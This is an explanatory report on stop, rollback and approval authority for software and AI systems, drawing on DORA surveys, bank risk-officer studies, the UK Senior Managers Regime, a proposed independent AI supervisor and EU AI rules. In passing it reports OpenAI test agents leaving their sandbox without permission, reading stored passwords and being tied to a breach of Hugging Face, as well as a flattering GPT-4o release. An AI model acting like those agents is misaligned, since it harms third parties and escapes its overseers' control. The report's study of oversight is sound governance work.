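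Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported the first four years of this work in their book *Accelerate*. It draws on 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 companies, according to *Book review Accelerate and my experience in high performing organisations* (2022). The book compared teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board for all changes, teams that needed it only for risky changes, teams that relied on review by colleagues, and teams with no approval process. Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, fewer releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process at all.

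DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 new respondents, bringing the six-year total to more than 31,000, and again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains why such review might cause failures. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them together. A team that makes 60 changes a month can release three on each of 20 working days. If it has to wait for a monthly board meeting, it releases all 60 at once, and an engineer looking for the cause of a failure has 60 changes to check instead of three. DORA also thinks people far from a change may not understand its implications.

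These findings concern permission to release a change, not permission to stop a system. But a rollback is also a change, so a company that sends every change to a board will send rollbacks there too unless it exempts them. The slower recovery reported in *Accelerate* could be because some companies have no exemption, or have an emergency procedure that staff rarely use. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency.

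The surveys can't show whether approval boards make software less reliable. Each respondent both describes the approval process and estimates the results, so someone irritated by a board may rate everything about the team a little lower. Few respondents are likely to look up their exact failure rate. Unreliable software may also lead to boards, since companies often add approvals after a run of outages. DORA's best-known comparisons are easy to misread. In *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, the best teams recover in minutes and fewer than 15% of their changes fail, while the weakest take weeks and 46 to 60% fail. These groups differ in many ways besides approval. RedMonk (2025), a software analyst firm, adds that DORA sorts each year's respondents into clusters and that companies are wrong to use the results as fixed benchmarks.

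The consultancy Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found no relationship between sending all changes to a board and better availability or fewer failures, although effective change management in general was strongly linked to availability. The British financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed about a million changes at financial firms. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary, boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they examined, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. The high approval rate suggests that boards add little, but staff may have dropped their worst proposals before the meeting.

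DORA still wants boards to coordinate between teams and decide trade-offs that need senior approval, such as how much risk the business will accept to release sooner. Deciding in advance when staff may stop a system involves the same kind of trade-off.

### AI-written code and the Amazon dispute

AI tools let programmers make more changes, which creates more occasions for a rollback. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises the result as higher throughput, often with lower stability. In 2024, DORA had associated a 25% increase in AI use with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. TechTarget notes that DORA measured these outcomes differently in 2025, so the throughput results for the two years aren't precisely comparable.

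Telemetry, meaning data that software records automatically, avoids the problem of self-reporting. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* cites Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. In Faros's data on about 22,000 developers over two years, the chance of an incident per merged change more than tripled, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros has an interest in alarming managers, and neither its figures nor DORA's prove that AI caused the failures. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), a Japanese account of DORA's June 2026 report on the financial return from AI, testing and change approval become bottlenecks once individual programmers write code much faster.

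In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had responded to outages with a rule of the kind DORA advises against. Customers had been unable to check out or see prices for nearly six hours. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shopping site's technology, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed approval from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted changes.

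Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement existed, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). In its own reply, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements "false". It acknowledged that in one of the recent incidents an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents.

Internal documents suggest that Amazon's denial was incomplete. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell wrote of introducing "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents. Amazon did not address Treadwell's note in its reply. He may have proposed a rule that the company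 never adopted, but this is unconfirmed. After an earlier incident in its cloud business, Amazon did announce mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is much closer to DORA's advice.

A senior reviewer would have caught the wiki mistake only if he knew that the page was out of date. Amazon says its systems let one engineer's error spread further than it should have, which suggests that limiting how much one change can affect would have helped more. Any company that adopts a sign-off rule should exempt rollbacks and emergency repairs. Otherwise an engineer who uses an AI tool to write a fix at three in the morning will have to find a senior colleague before applying it.

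### When it pays to stop without asking

Suppose an alarm on a company's AI service has a 5% chance of being real. If the alarm is real, the service does $2 million of harm an hour until somebody stops it. The on-call engineer can stop it at once, or wait six hours for an executive's answer. A needless stop costs $200,000.

If she waits, the expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million × 6 = $600,000. If she stops the service immediately, she loses the $200,000 only if the alarm is false, so the expected loss is 0.95 × $200,000 = $190,000. She should stop it even though the alarm is probably false.

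In general, stopping without asking is better when

p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, h the harm per hour, t the hours spent waiting, and c the cost of a needless stop. The cost of stopping appears only on the right because the company would have to stop for a real fault anyway. The formula also assumes steady harm and an executive who always gives the right answer. If he sometimes gets it wrong, asking is worth less.

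Each row of the table changes one number and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of stopping now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $190,000 | Stop |
| The answer takes 1 hour | $100,000 | $190,000 | Ask |
| The alarm has a 1% chance of being real | $120,000 | $198,000 | Ask |
| The harm is $500,000 an hour | $150,000 | $190,000 | Ask |
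| A needless stop costs $1 million | $600,000 | $950,000 | Ask |

Waiting for a senior's approval becomes the better choice if the wait falls below 1.9 hours, the chance of a real fault falls below about 1.6%, the harm falls below about $633,000 an hour, or a needless stop costs more than about $632,000. At Knight Capital's average loss of about $10 million a minute, with the other numbers unchanged, the longest wait worth accepting would have been about 22 seconds.

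So the case against asking for approval is strong only when the answer is slow. An executive who reliably answers in 15 minutes reduces the expected loss from waiting to $25,000, far less than the cost of stopping. But he also has to be able to tell in that time whether the alarm is real. If he knows no more than the engineer, he can only guess or ask for more information, and the company pays for the delay without avoiding any needless stops.

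A measure short of a full stop may cost less. Suppose the engineer can throttle the service (limit how much customers can use it), which costs $40,000 if the alarm is false and prevents 80% of the harm if it is real. If she throttles it and then waits six hours for the executive, the expected cost is 0.05 × $12 million × 0.2, plus 0.95 × $40,000, or $158,000, compared with $190,000 for stopping outright. If throttling prevents less than about three-quarters of the harm, the full stop has the lower expected cost.

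### A written ladder of stops

Managers can do this arithmetic beforehand so that nobody has to do it during an incident. They can then write down a list of pre-authorised stops, from least to most disruptive. The illustrative list below is for a company that sells access to a model. The deadlines run from the alarm.

| Step | When to use it | Who may order it | Deadline | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
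| Throttle | Wrong or harmful answers rise above a set share | Software automatically, or any on-call engineer | 5 minutes | The on-call engineer |
| Remove a feature or tool | The alarm points to one function, such as web browsing | On-call engineer | 15 minutes | Duty manager |
| Rollback | The fault followed a release, and staff have tested the older version with the current settings | On-call engineer, who then informs the incident commander | 30 minutes | Head of the product, with a reviewer from another team |
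| Pause | The milder steps have failed, or nobody can explain a serious alarm | Incident commander, if the duty executive hasn't answered or cleared the alarm | 30 minutes | Duty executive for a false alarm; otherwise the head of safety and the chief executive |
| Shutdown | Staff can find neither a repair nor a safe earlier version | Chief executive | Days, with the pause still in force | Chief executive, with the board committee's approval |

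Staff can skip steps. If they have confirmed that a model is giving one customer's data to another, they should go straight to a pause or a rollback, because the problem is almost certainly real and waiting gains nothing.

The commander tries to reach an executive before pausing the whole service because a needless pause costs much more than throttling. Suppose a needless pause costs $1 million, and the harm is still $2 million an hour. If the alarm has a 50% chance of being real, the company should wait no longer than 30 minutes. If the chance is only 5%, it can wait up to nine and a half hours, which is one reason to throttle first and look for better evidence. When the 30 minutes run out, the system stops by default, as Toyota's line does when the team leader can't help in time.

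The shutdown is not urgent because the pause has already halted the harm. Executives can take several days to decide on it, and the decision needs their judgment about contracts, customers and the law.

A company that tests models internally would need different conditions, which could include an agent reaching the internet or contacting other agents. The ladder would stop test runs rather than customer services. The company would also need to state that a hacking test does not excuse such behaviour, since OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June 2026 that such a test could continue.

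### Why restarting needs higher approval

A restart is less urgent than a stop. A faulty system does an unknown amount of harm each hour it keeps running, whereas keeping it off costs the company some revenue, which it can estimate. The company can therefore wait for people who take longer to reach before restarting the system.

Suppose the $200,000 cost of a needless stop comes from six hours of lost business, or about $33,000 an hour. Staff believe they have repaired a real fault, but there is a 10% chance they haven't. If they restart now and the fault remains, it would again take six hours to notice and stop the harm. A 12-hour review would cost $400,000 and might reduce the chance of failure to 2%. That would cut expected harm by 0.08 × $12 million = $960,000, which is more than the review costs, so the review is worth the wait.

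Senior people can also contribute more at this stage. They can ask several teams what they have seen, which nobody did well enough before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026. They are also less likely than the product's own team to treat getting the product back online as the main goal. A chief executive with a sales target may feel the same pressure, so the table adds the head of safety. DORA's evidence against approval boards mostly concerns routine changes, and its advice to give high-risk changes extra scrutiny would cover a restart after a serious fault.

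However, requiring senior approval for every restart would discourage engineers from stopping. If a false alarm also led to a 12-hour review, a needless stop would cost $600,000, not $200,000. The expected cost of stopping in the first example would rise from $190,000 to $570,000, nearly as much as waiting for permission, so engineers would hesitate. Under the rules in the table, the on-call engineer can therefore lift a throttle herself, and the duty executive can end a pause as soon as staff have shown that the alarm was false.

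### What front-line staff need from senior managers

If each alarm has a 5% chance of being a real fault, 19 out of 20 stops will be needless. Over 20 alarms, stopping every time costs the company $3.8 million, while always waiting for permission costs it $12 million. But an engineer who follows the ladder will look wrong 19 times for each time she looks right, and a manager who judges each stop separately will soon teach her to wait. Only people senior enough to take responsibility for the losses can promise to judge her by whether she followed the written condition, and they have to keep that promise after an expensive mistake.

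They also have to fund a duty executive who answers the phone, on-call engineers with enough time to investigate, and regular tests of whether the old version still works. Toyota's team leaders are available because Toyota hired enough of them. A company that publishes a ladder but fills every engineer's day with product deadlines will probably get results closer to Ford's two pulls a week.

Commercial pressure will also affect the thresholds. After a few needless stops, a sales director may ask to raise the share of wrong answers that triggers throttling, and he may be right, since a threshold that is too sensitive wastes money. Senior managers should decide this by comparing the needless stops with the harm the real ones prevented. They should also review faults where nobody stopped the system, because counting needless stops won't reveal a threshold that is set too high.

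## Banks and the rank of the chief risk officer

A bank's chief risk officer is the executive responsible for identifying and limiting its risks, and should resist a sales director's request for looser limits. If rank matters, a risk officer who can take a warning past the chief executive should restrain a bank better than one who can't. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 is the closest thing to a measured test of this. American banks had invested heavily in home loans and securities built from them, and when borrowers stopped paying, some banks lost far more than others. Researchers could then compare the banks' losses with how each had organised its risk management before the crisis.

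The comparison provides only indirect evidence about speed. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, point out that a bank that recognised the danger in 2006 could still sell its mortgage securities easily and insure against losses fairly cheaply. But the main studies measured the losses that followed, not how long each bank took to act.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

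Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 with each bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank lost 38% of its value over that period.

Only 85 banks, most of them large, published enough detail to show whom the risk officer reported to. He reported directly to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six, while the other 72 had neither arrangement. After allowing for differences such as size, capital and the share of assets in loans, Aebi and colleagues found that, compared with the 72, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher where he reported to the board and about 28 points lower where he reported to the chief executive. On average, $100 of shares in the 85 banks fell to about $74. At an otherwise typical bank,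 the figure would have been about $98 if he reported to the board and $46 if he reported to the chief executive. Profits showed the same pattern.

These differences are very large, but they come from 13 banks, so one or two unusual banks in either group could have changed them a lot. The reporting line mattered more than the title. About one bank in eight had its risk officer on the executive board, and the share returns of those banks were not significantly different from the others'.

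Having a board risk committee did not help by itself either. In the 85-bank sample, a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting it held during the year with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than a bank without one, and the average committee met about four times.

Independent directors and directors with experience in finance did not improve returns, and in some tests their banks did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that looked profitable at the time. If so, greater caution among directors can't fully explain why it helped for the chief risk officer to report to the board. Another possible reason is that the chief executive could no longer decide alone which warnings the directors heard.

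### How strong the risk officer was

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 of the largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored a company on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether he was an executive officer
- whether he was among the five best-paid executives
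- how his pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A statistical method then combined the six measures into one index, weighting them to capture as much of the variation between companies as possible. The index doesn't include whom the risk officer reported to, so it measures the officer's standing differently from how Aebi and colleagues did.

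Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's shares on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. It averaged 4.7%. They controlled for size, profits, capital, bad loans and other features. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the typical distance of a company from the average, was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, tail risk was 13.2% lower. The average fall on those days would be about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%, a modest improvement.

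The effects were larger in the crisis. The same rise in the index was associated with a return on assets 89% above the 2007–2008 average, though that average was low. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of the crisis figures because the comparison could not account for unobserved differences between companies.

The study also looked for signs that strong risk officers had kept their banks out of trouble in the first place. At first, companies with a higher index seemed to hold less of the riskier kind of mortgage security. But the very largest companies held a disproportionate amount, and once the calculation allowed for this, the link shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that well-controlled banks lost less is therefore stronger than the evidence that their risk officers stopped them from buying the securities that started the crisis.

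Rank alone also explains little of the result. Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the directors' oversight. Higher pay was linked mainly to better profits in the crisis, while better oversight was linked mainly to fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns. When they compared each company with itself over the years, neither factor was significantly linked to tail risk on its own.

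### Did cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

The most serious objection to both studies is that a bank whose leaders dislike risk may lend carefully and also give its risk officer a large salary and a line to the board. Such a bank would do well in a crisis even if the risk officer had no influence. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this objection in their own data. Companies that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the years that followed and strengthened it no faster than others did, which suggests a lasting culture more than learning from the crisis.

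Comparing each company with itself answers part of the objection, because a culture that never changes can't explain why a company's tail risk fell after its index rose. The comparison doesn't rule out a change in the company's attitude to risk, though. For example, a new chief executive might cut lending and promote the risk officer in the same year.

To address that, Ellul and Yerramilli needed something that changed a company's risk management without reflecting its own attitude to risk. They used the average change in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other companies of similar size, reasoning that a bank may copy its peers regardless of its own attitude to risk. The results held, but with at most 72 companies sorted into ten size groups, each average came from only about half a dozen peers. Banks of similar size may also have had other things in common, such as moving into the same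 new businesses after Congress loosened the rules in 1999.

Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such method. They used governance data from before the crisis, so the losses could not have caused the reporting line. They also repeated the test controlling for each bank's performance in 1998, and the result held for the 75 banks that existed then. Neither step rules out that a cautious culture shaped both the reporting line and the lending.

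A law that forces banks to appoint risk officers would allow a fairer comparison, because the appointments would not reflect the banks' own caution. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. A Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, uses this requirement as a natural experiment. The design can test whether having a risk officer matters, but not whether he should outrank or bypass anyone.

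### When risk officers added risk

Other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. After banks appointed chief risk officers, they sharply increased their holdings of new and untested derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a group of borrowers repays.

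Pernell and her co-authors offer two explanations. Many risk officers had learned to seek the highest return for a given amount of risk, so they saw a wide safety margin as waste and used derivatives to take the bank up to its limits. Other managers may also have become less careful once someone else was responsible for risk, according to the American Sociological Association, which published the study. *Be Careful What You Regulate* (UC Irvine, 2015), a talk by Dobbin on the same research, adds that chief executives and institutional investors with large stakes in a bank held the risk officers back. Aebi and colleagues found no benefit from the chief executive's shareholding, and worse returns at banks where large investors owned more.

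The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Pernell and her co-authors studied the appointment of a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much influence the officer had once appointed. A bank could appoint one to satisfy regulators and then ignore him. The direction of causation is also uncertain in both cases. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk management at companies that traded more derivatives, so a bank may have hired a risk officer because it planned to expand its trading.

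JPMorgan Chase's experience does not fit any simple rule about chief risk officers. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* reports that when the bank's chief risk officer retired shortly before the crisis, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, took over the job until the bank found a replacement. The risk officer therefore had no independence from the chief executive, yet JPMorgan came through the crisis better than most of its rivals. In 2012, when it had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in London, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012).

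### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups, had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, according to a review published in April 2023 by the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank. During those months the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates faster than it had in decades, which cut the value of the long-term bonds the bank had bought with customers' deposits. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

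The review gives reasons to doubt that the vacancy was the main cause of the failure, though a permanent risk officer might have pressed the bank to sell the bonds earlier or protect itself against higher rates. The bank had been breaking its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it had a chief risk officer. When its models showed a problem in 2022, managers changed the models' assumptions to make the risk look smaller. It also had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A bank that leaves such a post empty for eight months in a year like 2022 probably wouldn't have listened closely to whoever held it.

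### Three lines inside a company

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. People who run the business, such as lenders and traders, manage the risks they take. Specialists in risk and compliance, usually under the chief risk officer, set limits and challenge the business's decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board, so that managers can't easily suppress their findings. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020.

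The studies of reporting lines concern risk officers, who sit between the business managers and the auditors. Auditors already have a route to the board, but a risk officer's budget and bonus often depend on the executive whose plans the officer has to challenge.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) applies the framework to AI developers. Research and product teams would own the risks of the models they build. Separate risk, legal and compliance staff would advise and check them, and an internal audit team would assess the whole system for the board. Schuett argues that this could close gaps in responsibility for risks, make existing safety practices more effective and help directors oversee managers.

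The model could have helped OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The researchers who ran the hacking tests owned the risk, and the on-call responders were checking the researchers' work when they advised on 27 June that the test could continue. An internal auditor who regularly reviewed a sample of such advice would have had 14 days to question it before the breach of Hugging Face. Weekly reviews would probably have been frequent enough, but annual ones would not.

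Because the model makes three groups responsible for safety, each can assume that another has dealt with a problem. Pernell's explanation of bankers' behaviour suggests the same weakness. The model also doesn't specify who can stop a system at night, so a company could fill all three lines and still leave its engineers unsure whether they may act.

### A name for every duty

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager before they start. The bank must write a statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map showing how they fit together. Regulators also publish a list of duties that a bank must assign to named senior managers.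 They can penalise a senior manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The American rule behind Knight Capital's annual certification required the chief executive to sign for everything once a year. The British regime makes a different named person responsible for each duty all year. A British bank may also normally fill a vacant post with a stand-in for only 12 weeks before it needs the regulators' approval for a successor. In America, Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer for roughly three times that long.

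The evidence on the regime's effects is thin. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of respondents thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. But they worked for the supervised firms and may have wanted to please the regulator. There is also no comparable group of British banks outside the regime, and no crisis on the scale of 2008 has tested it.

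Penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter of complaint. A case closer to the subject of rollbacks began in April 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and left many people unable to use their accounts. Five years later, regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready. Managers who expect to be held personally responsible may prepare more carefully, but a penalty that comes years later won't speed up the recovery of a failed service.

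An AI developer could copy the useful part of the banking rules without any law requiring it. Its statement of responsibilities would have to name someone responsible for withdrawing a model, for pausing tests and for approving a restart. Any reader would notice a gap in the responsibilities map, such as the one in xAI's safety framework, which doesn't say who decides on a shutdown.

### A supervisor the laboratory does not pay

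*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a named person and combines it with the way governments supervise banks. It proposes three measures for companies that build advanced AI.

The developer would name an owner for every consequential decision, including earlier choices such as which incidents to class as minor. Before acting, it would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether it could reverse the decision, and it would add the outcome later. Objections would have to come from somebody whose pay doesn't depend on going ahead. An outside supervisor would see the full record, including the objectors' names, and the public would see a summary. If OpenAI had kept such a record in April 2025, it would show who decided to release the flattering version of GPT-4o despite the testers' doubts. Each AI agent would also need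 a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless somebody renewed it.

The supervisor would be a team inside the laboratory with the same access as employees. Participating laboratories would pay for these teams through a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company could punish its supervisor by cutting off the money. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. It could also halt actions on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated ability level, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive.

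For each generation of model, the developer would also publish how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were set in advance. For example, a company might finish a new model every three months while a review takes one team four months.

| Model | Finished | Review completed | Wait for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
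| Second | Month 3 | Month 8 | 5 months |
| Third | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Fourth | Month 9 | Month 16 | 7 months |

Suppose a company has built two more models by the time anyone has checked its fourth. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished checking "review debt". They want each company to announce in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step. The company in this example could hire a second review team or build more slowly. They don't claim that a review must be faster than training, or that a long review is a good one.

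Rosenbacke and colleagues set out many of the proposal's limits. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work abroad. The supervisor would still rely on the laboratory for information, and many of the people able to do the job will have worked for a laboratory or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that none of the theory they draw on proves the measures would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may have an interest in its adoption.

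The list of actions is poorly suited to stopping agents quickly, because each item is something that a laboratory plans and could ask permission for. OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July without anyone's permission. Escalating a concern would also take time. If the named senior person and the board each had an hour to respond to an alert like OpenAI's of 19 July, the independent body would have heard of it only 40 minutes before the agents read the stored passwords. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, but they leave its rules for a later stage. This stop is the most important part of the design for halting agents quickly, because the supervisor could use it before arguing with managers.

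### The evaluators promised in September

When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, it compared the idea with bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the promise but think the comparison fails on three points. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, has a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order, and can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Evaluators who can only look and publish are closer to auditors.

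OpenAI's November contract with Apollo Research gives the evaluators four months inside the company, whereas Anthropic had spoken of permanent access. The reported terms include no power to halt a test or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that they could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

Evaluators who lack the power to stop an AI system may still help a company stop it sooner. For example, they could notice that agents are using a message board that staff had overlooked. Their limited role also makes it easier for a company to let them in, and a laboratory that has grown used to them might later accept a supervisor. But an evaluator who sees a danger at night can only call someone at the company, who may not agree that the system should be stopped.

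### Credit Suisse and the power nobody used

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had nearly everything that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for AI when Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, got into difficulties. Its legal powers extended to withdrawing the bank's licence, and it was funded by fees and levies on the whole industry. FINMA reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. These led to 382 demands for action, and it rated the risk as high or critical in 113 of them. Customers still kept withdrawing their money, and over a weekend in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take over the bank.

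Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor has to use its powers as well as hold them. FINMA used many of its milder powers but never the strongest, which was to withdraw the bank's licence. Doing that to a bank of that size could have caused the panic FINMA was trying to prevent, which makes its restraint easier to understand. The bank's managers presumably knew this, and repeated warnings carry little weight when the people receiving them don't expect stronger action to follow.

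FINMA asked afterwards for powers stronger than a warning but short of closing a bank, including fines and a regime like Britain's for senior managers. An AI supervisor that could only close a laboratory would have the same gap in its powers. It would hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and banks rely on, and the developer would expect it to hesitate. It would be much more likely to use a power to halt one test for 48 hours, because a mistaken halt would do little harm.

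## Laws, standards and company policies on who must be able to stop an AI system

The Swiss regulator could have closed Credit Suisse and chose not to, whereas rules on AI mostly leave it to companies to stop their own systems. Some rules make a senior person or a board committee responsible for safety, and others require a working way to stop the system. A company needs both, because an executive responsible for safety can do little without a quick way to halt a model, and having one helps little unless someone feels entitled to use it.

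| Rule | Responsible senior person or body | Working means of stopping | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Board committee, executives who own the risks, and a separate risk executive | Duty to withdraw or recall a model; no deadline or required mechanism | Optional way of complying with a binding law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseers with authority, at any rank | Stop button or similar procedure | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
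| California's SB 53 | None named; company publishes its own arrangements | None; company publishes how it responds to incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly disclosure, as in California | Mainly disclosure | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Independent board committee | None | No legal force |
| Delaware company law | Board of directors | None | Shareholders can sue; no ruling on an AI developer |
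| NIST's risk framework | Executive leadership | Mechanisms to switch a system off | Voluntary |

NIST, the US government's standards agency, is the only American body in the table that asks for both, and companies don't have to follow its advice.

### The European code for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed, offers those developers one way to show that they comply, though they may choose another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

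The code has the clearest stopping rule of any text in the table. A company that signs it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". Withdrawal ends further supply, and a recall also takes the model away from customers who already have it. The same duty applies if the company can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

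The code also sets conditions for a restart. The company must add safeguards, then once again identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. OpenAI's restart of 7 July 2026, which followed repairs to one server, would probably not have met these conditions.

The company, though, decides what counts as acceptable. It must define measurable levels of danger, include at least one that its model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company that sets lenient levels could keep a dangerous model running until the AI Office objected.

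The code's eighth commitment covers responsibility. A company can choose its own arrangement, but the code presumes that one with the following four parts is good enough:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates, and manage the response to serious incidents.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and "must not also be responsible" for research or products.
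- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks the system and reports to the board.

This is close to the three lines model that banks use, with the board above it. But the code puts incident response under the executives with the strongest commercial reason to keep a model running. The risk executive is more independent, but the code makes that person responsible for support and monitoring, with no express right to order a stop. A company could improve on the code by letting either the risk executive or the executive in charge of incident response order a pause, and requiring both to approve a restart.

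The code also requires boards to oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI cases suggest all four matter. For example, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response lacked information that another team had, and the company's new monitoring needs a lot of computing power. A head of safety who has to ask a product team for that computing power doesn't fully control the monitoring.

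The code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including not retaliating against anyone who gives "competent authorities" information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. This would protect an employee who wrote to the AI Office, but it would not clearly protect one who spoke to METR, as Korbak did, because METR is not a public authority.

### Reporting deadlines and recalls

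A company that has signed the code must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The reporting period starts when the company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| Incident | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
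| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights laws | 15 days |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. But on 5 July OpenAI had found evidence of an administrator-level break-in on the server its agents were using. If that was a serious breach and OpenAI already suspected the agents, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The first report has to set out the chain of events, so writing it by then might have forced OpenAI to ask the on-call responders and the team from May what they had seen.

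The two conditions are uncertain, and a company can meet every deadline while its system keeps running. The deadlines also serve European regulators, so they would not have obliged OpenAI to warn the Australian government about its health insurance portal.

If a developer does too little, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask it to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

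The European Commission's power to recall a general-purpose AI model isn't an emergency power, because the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which could take weeks. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, the rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. No recall has become public, so it is unclear how quickly the Commission would act.

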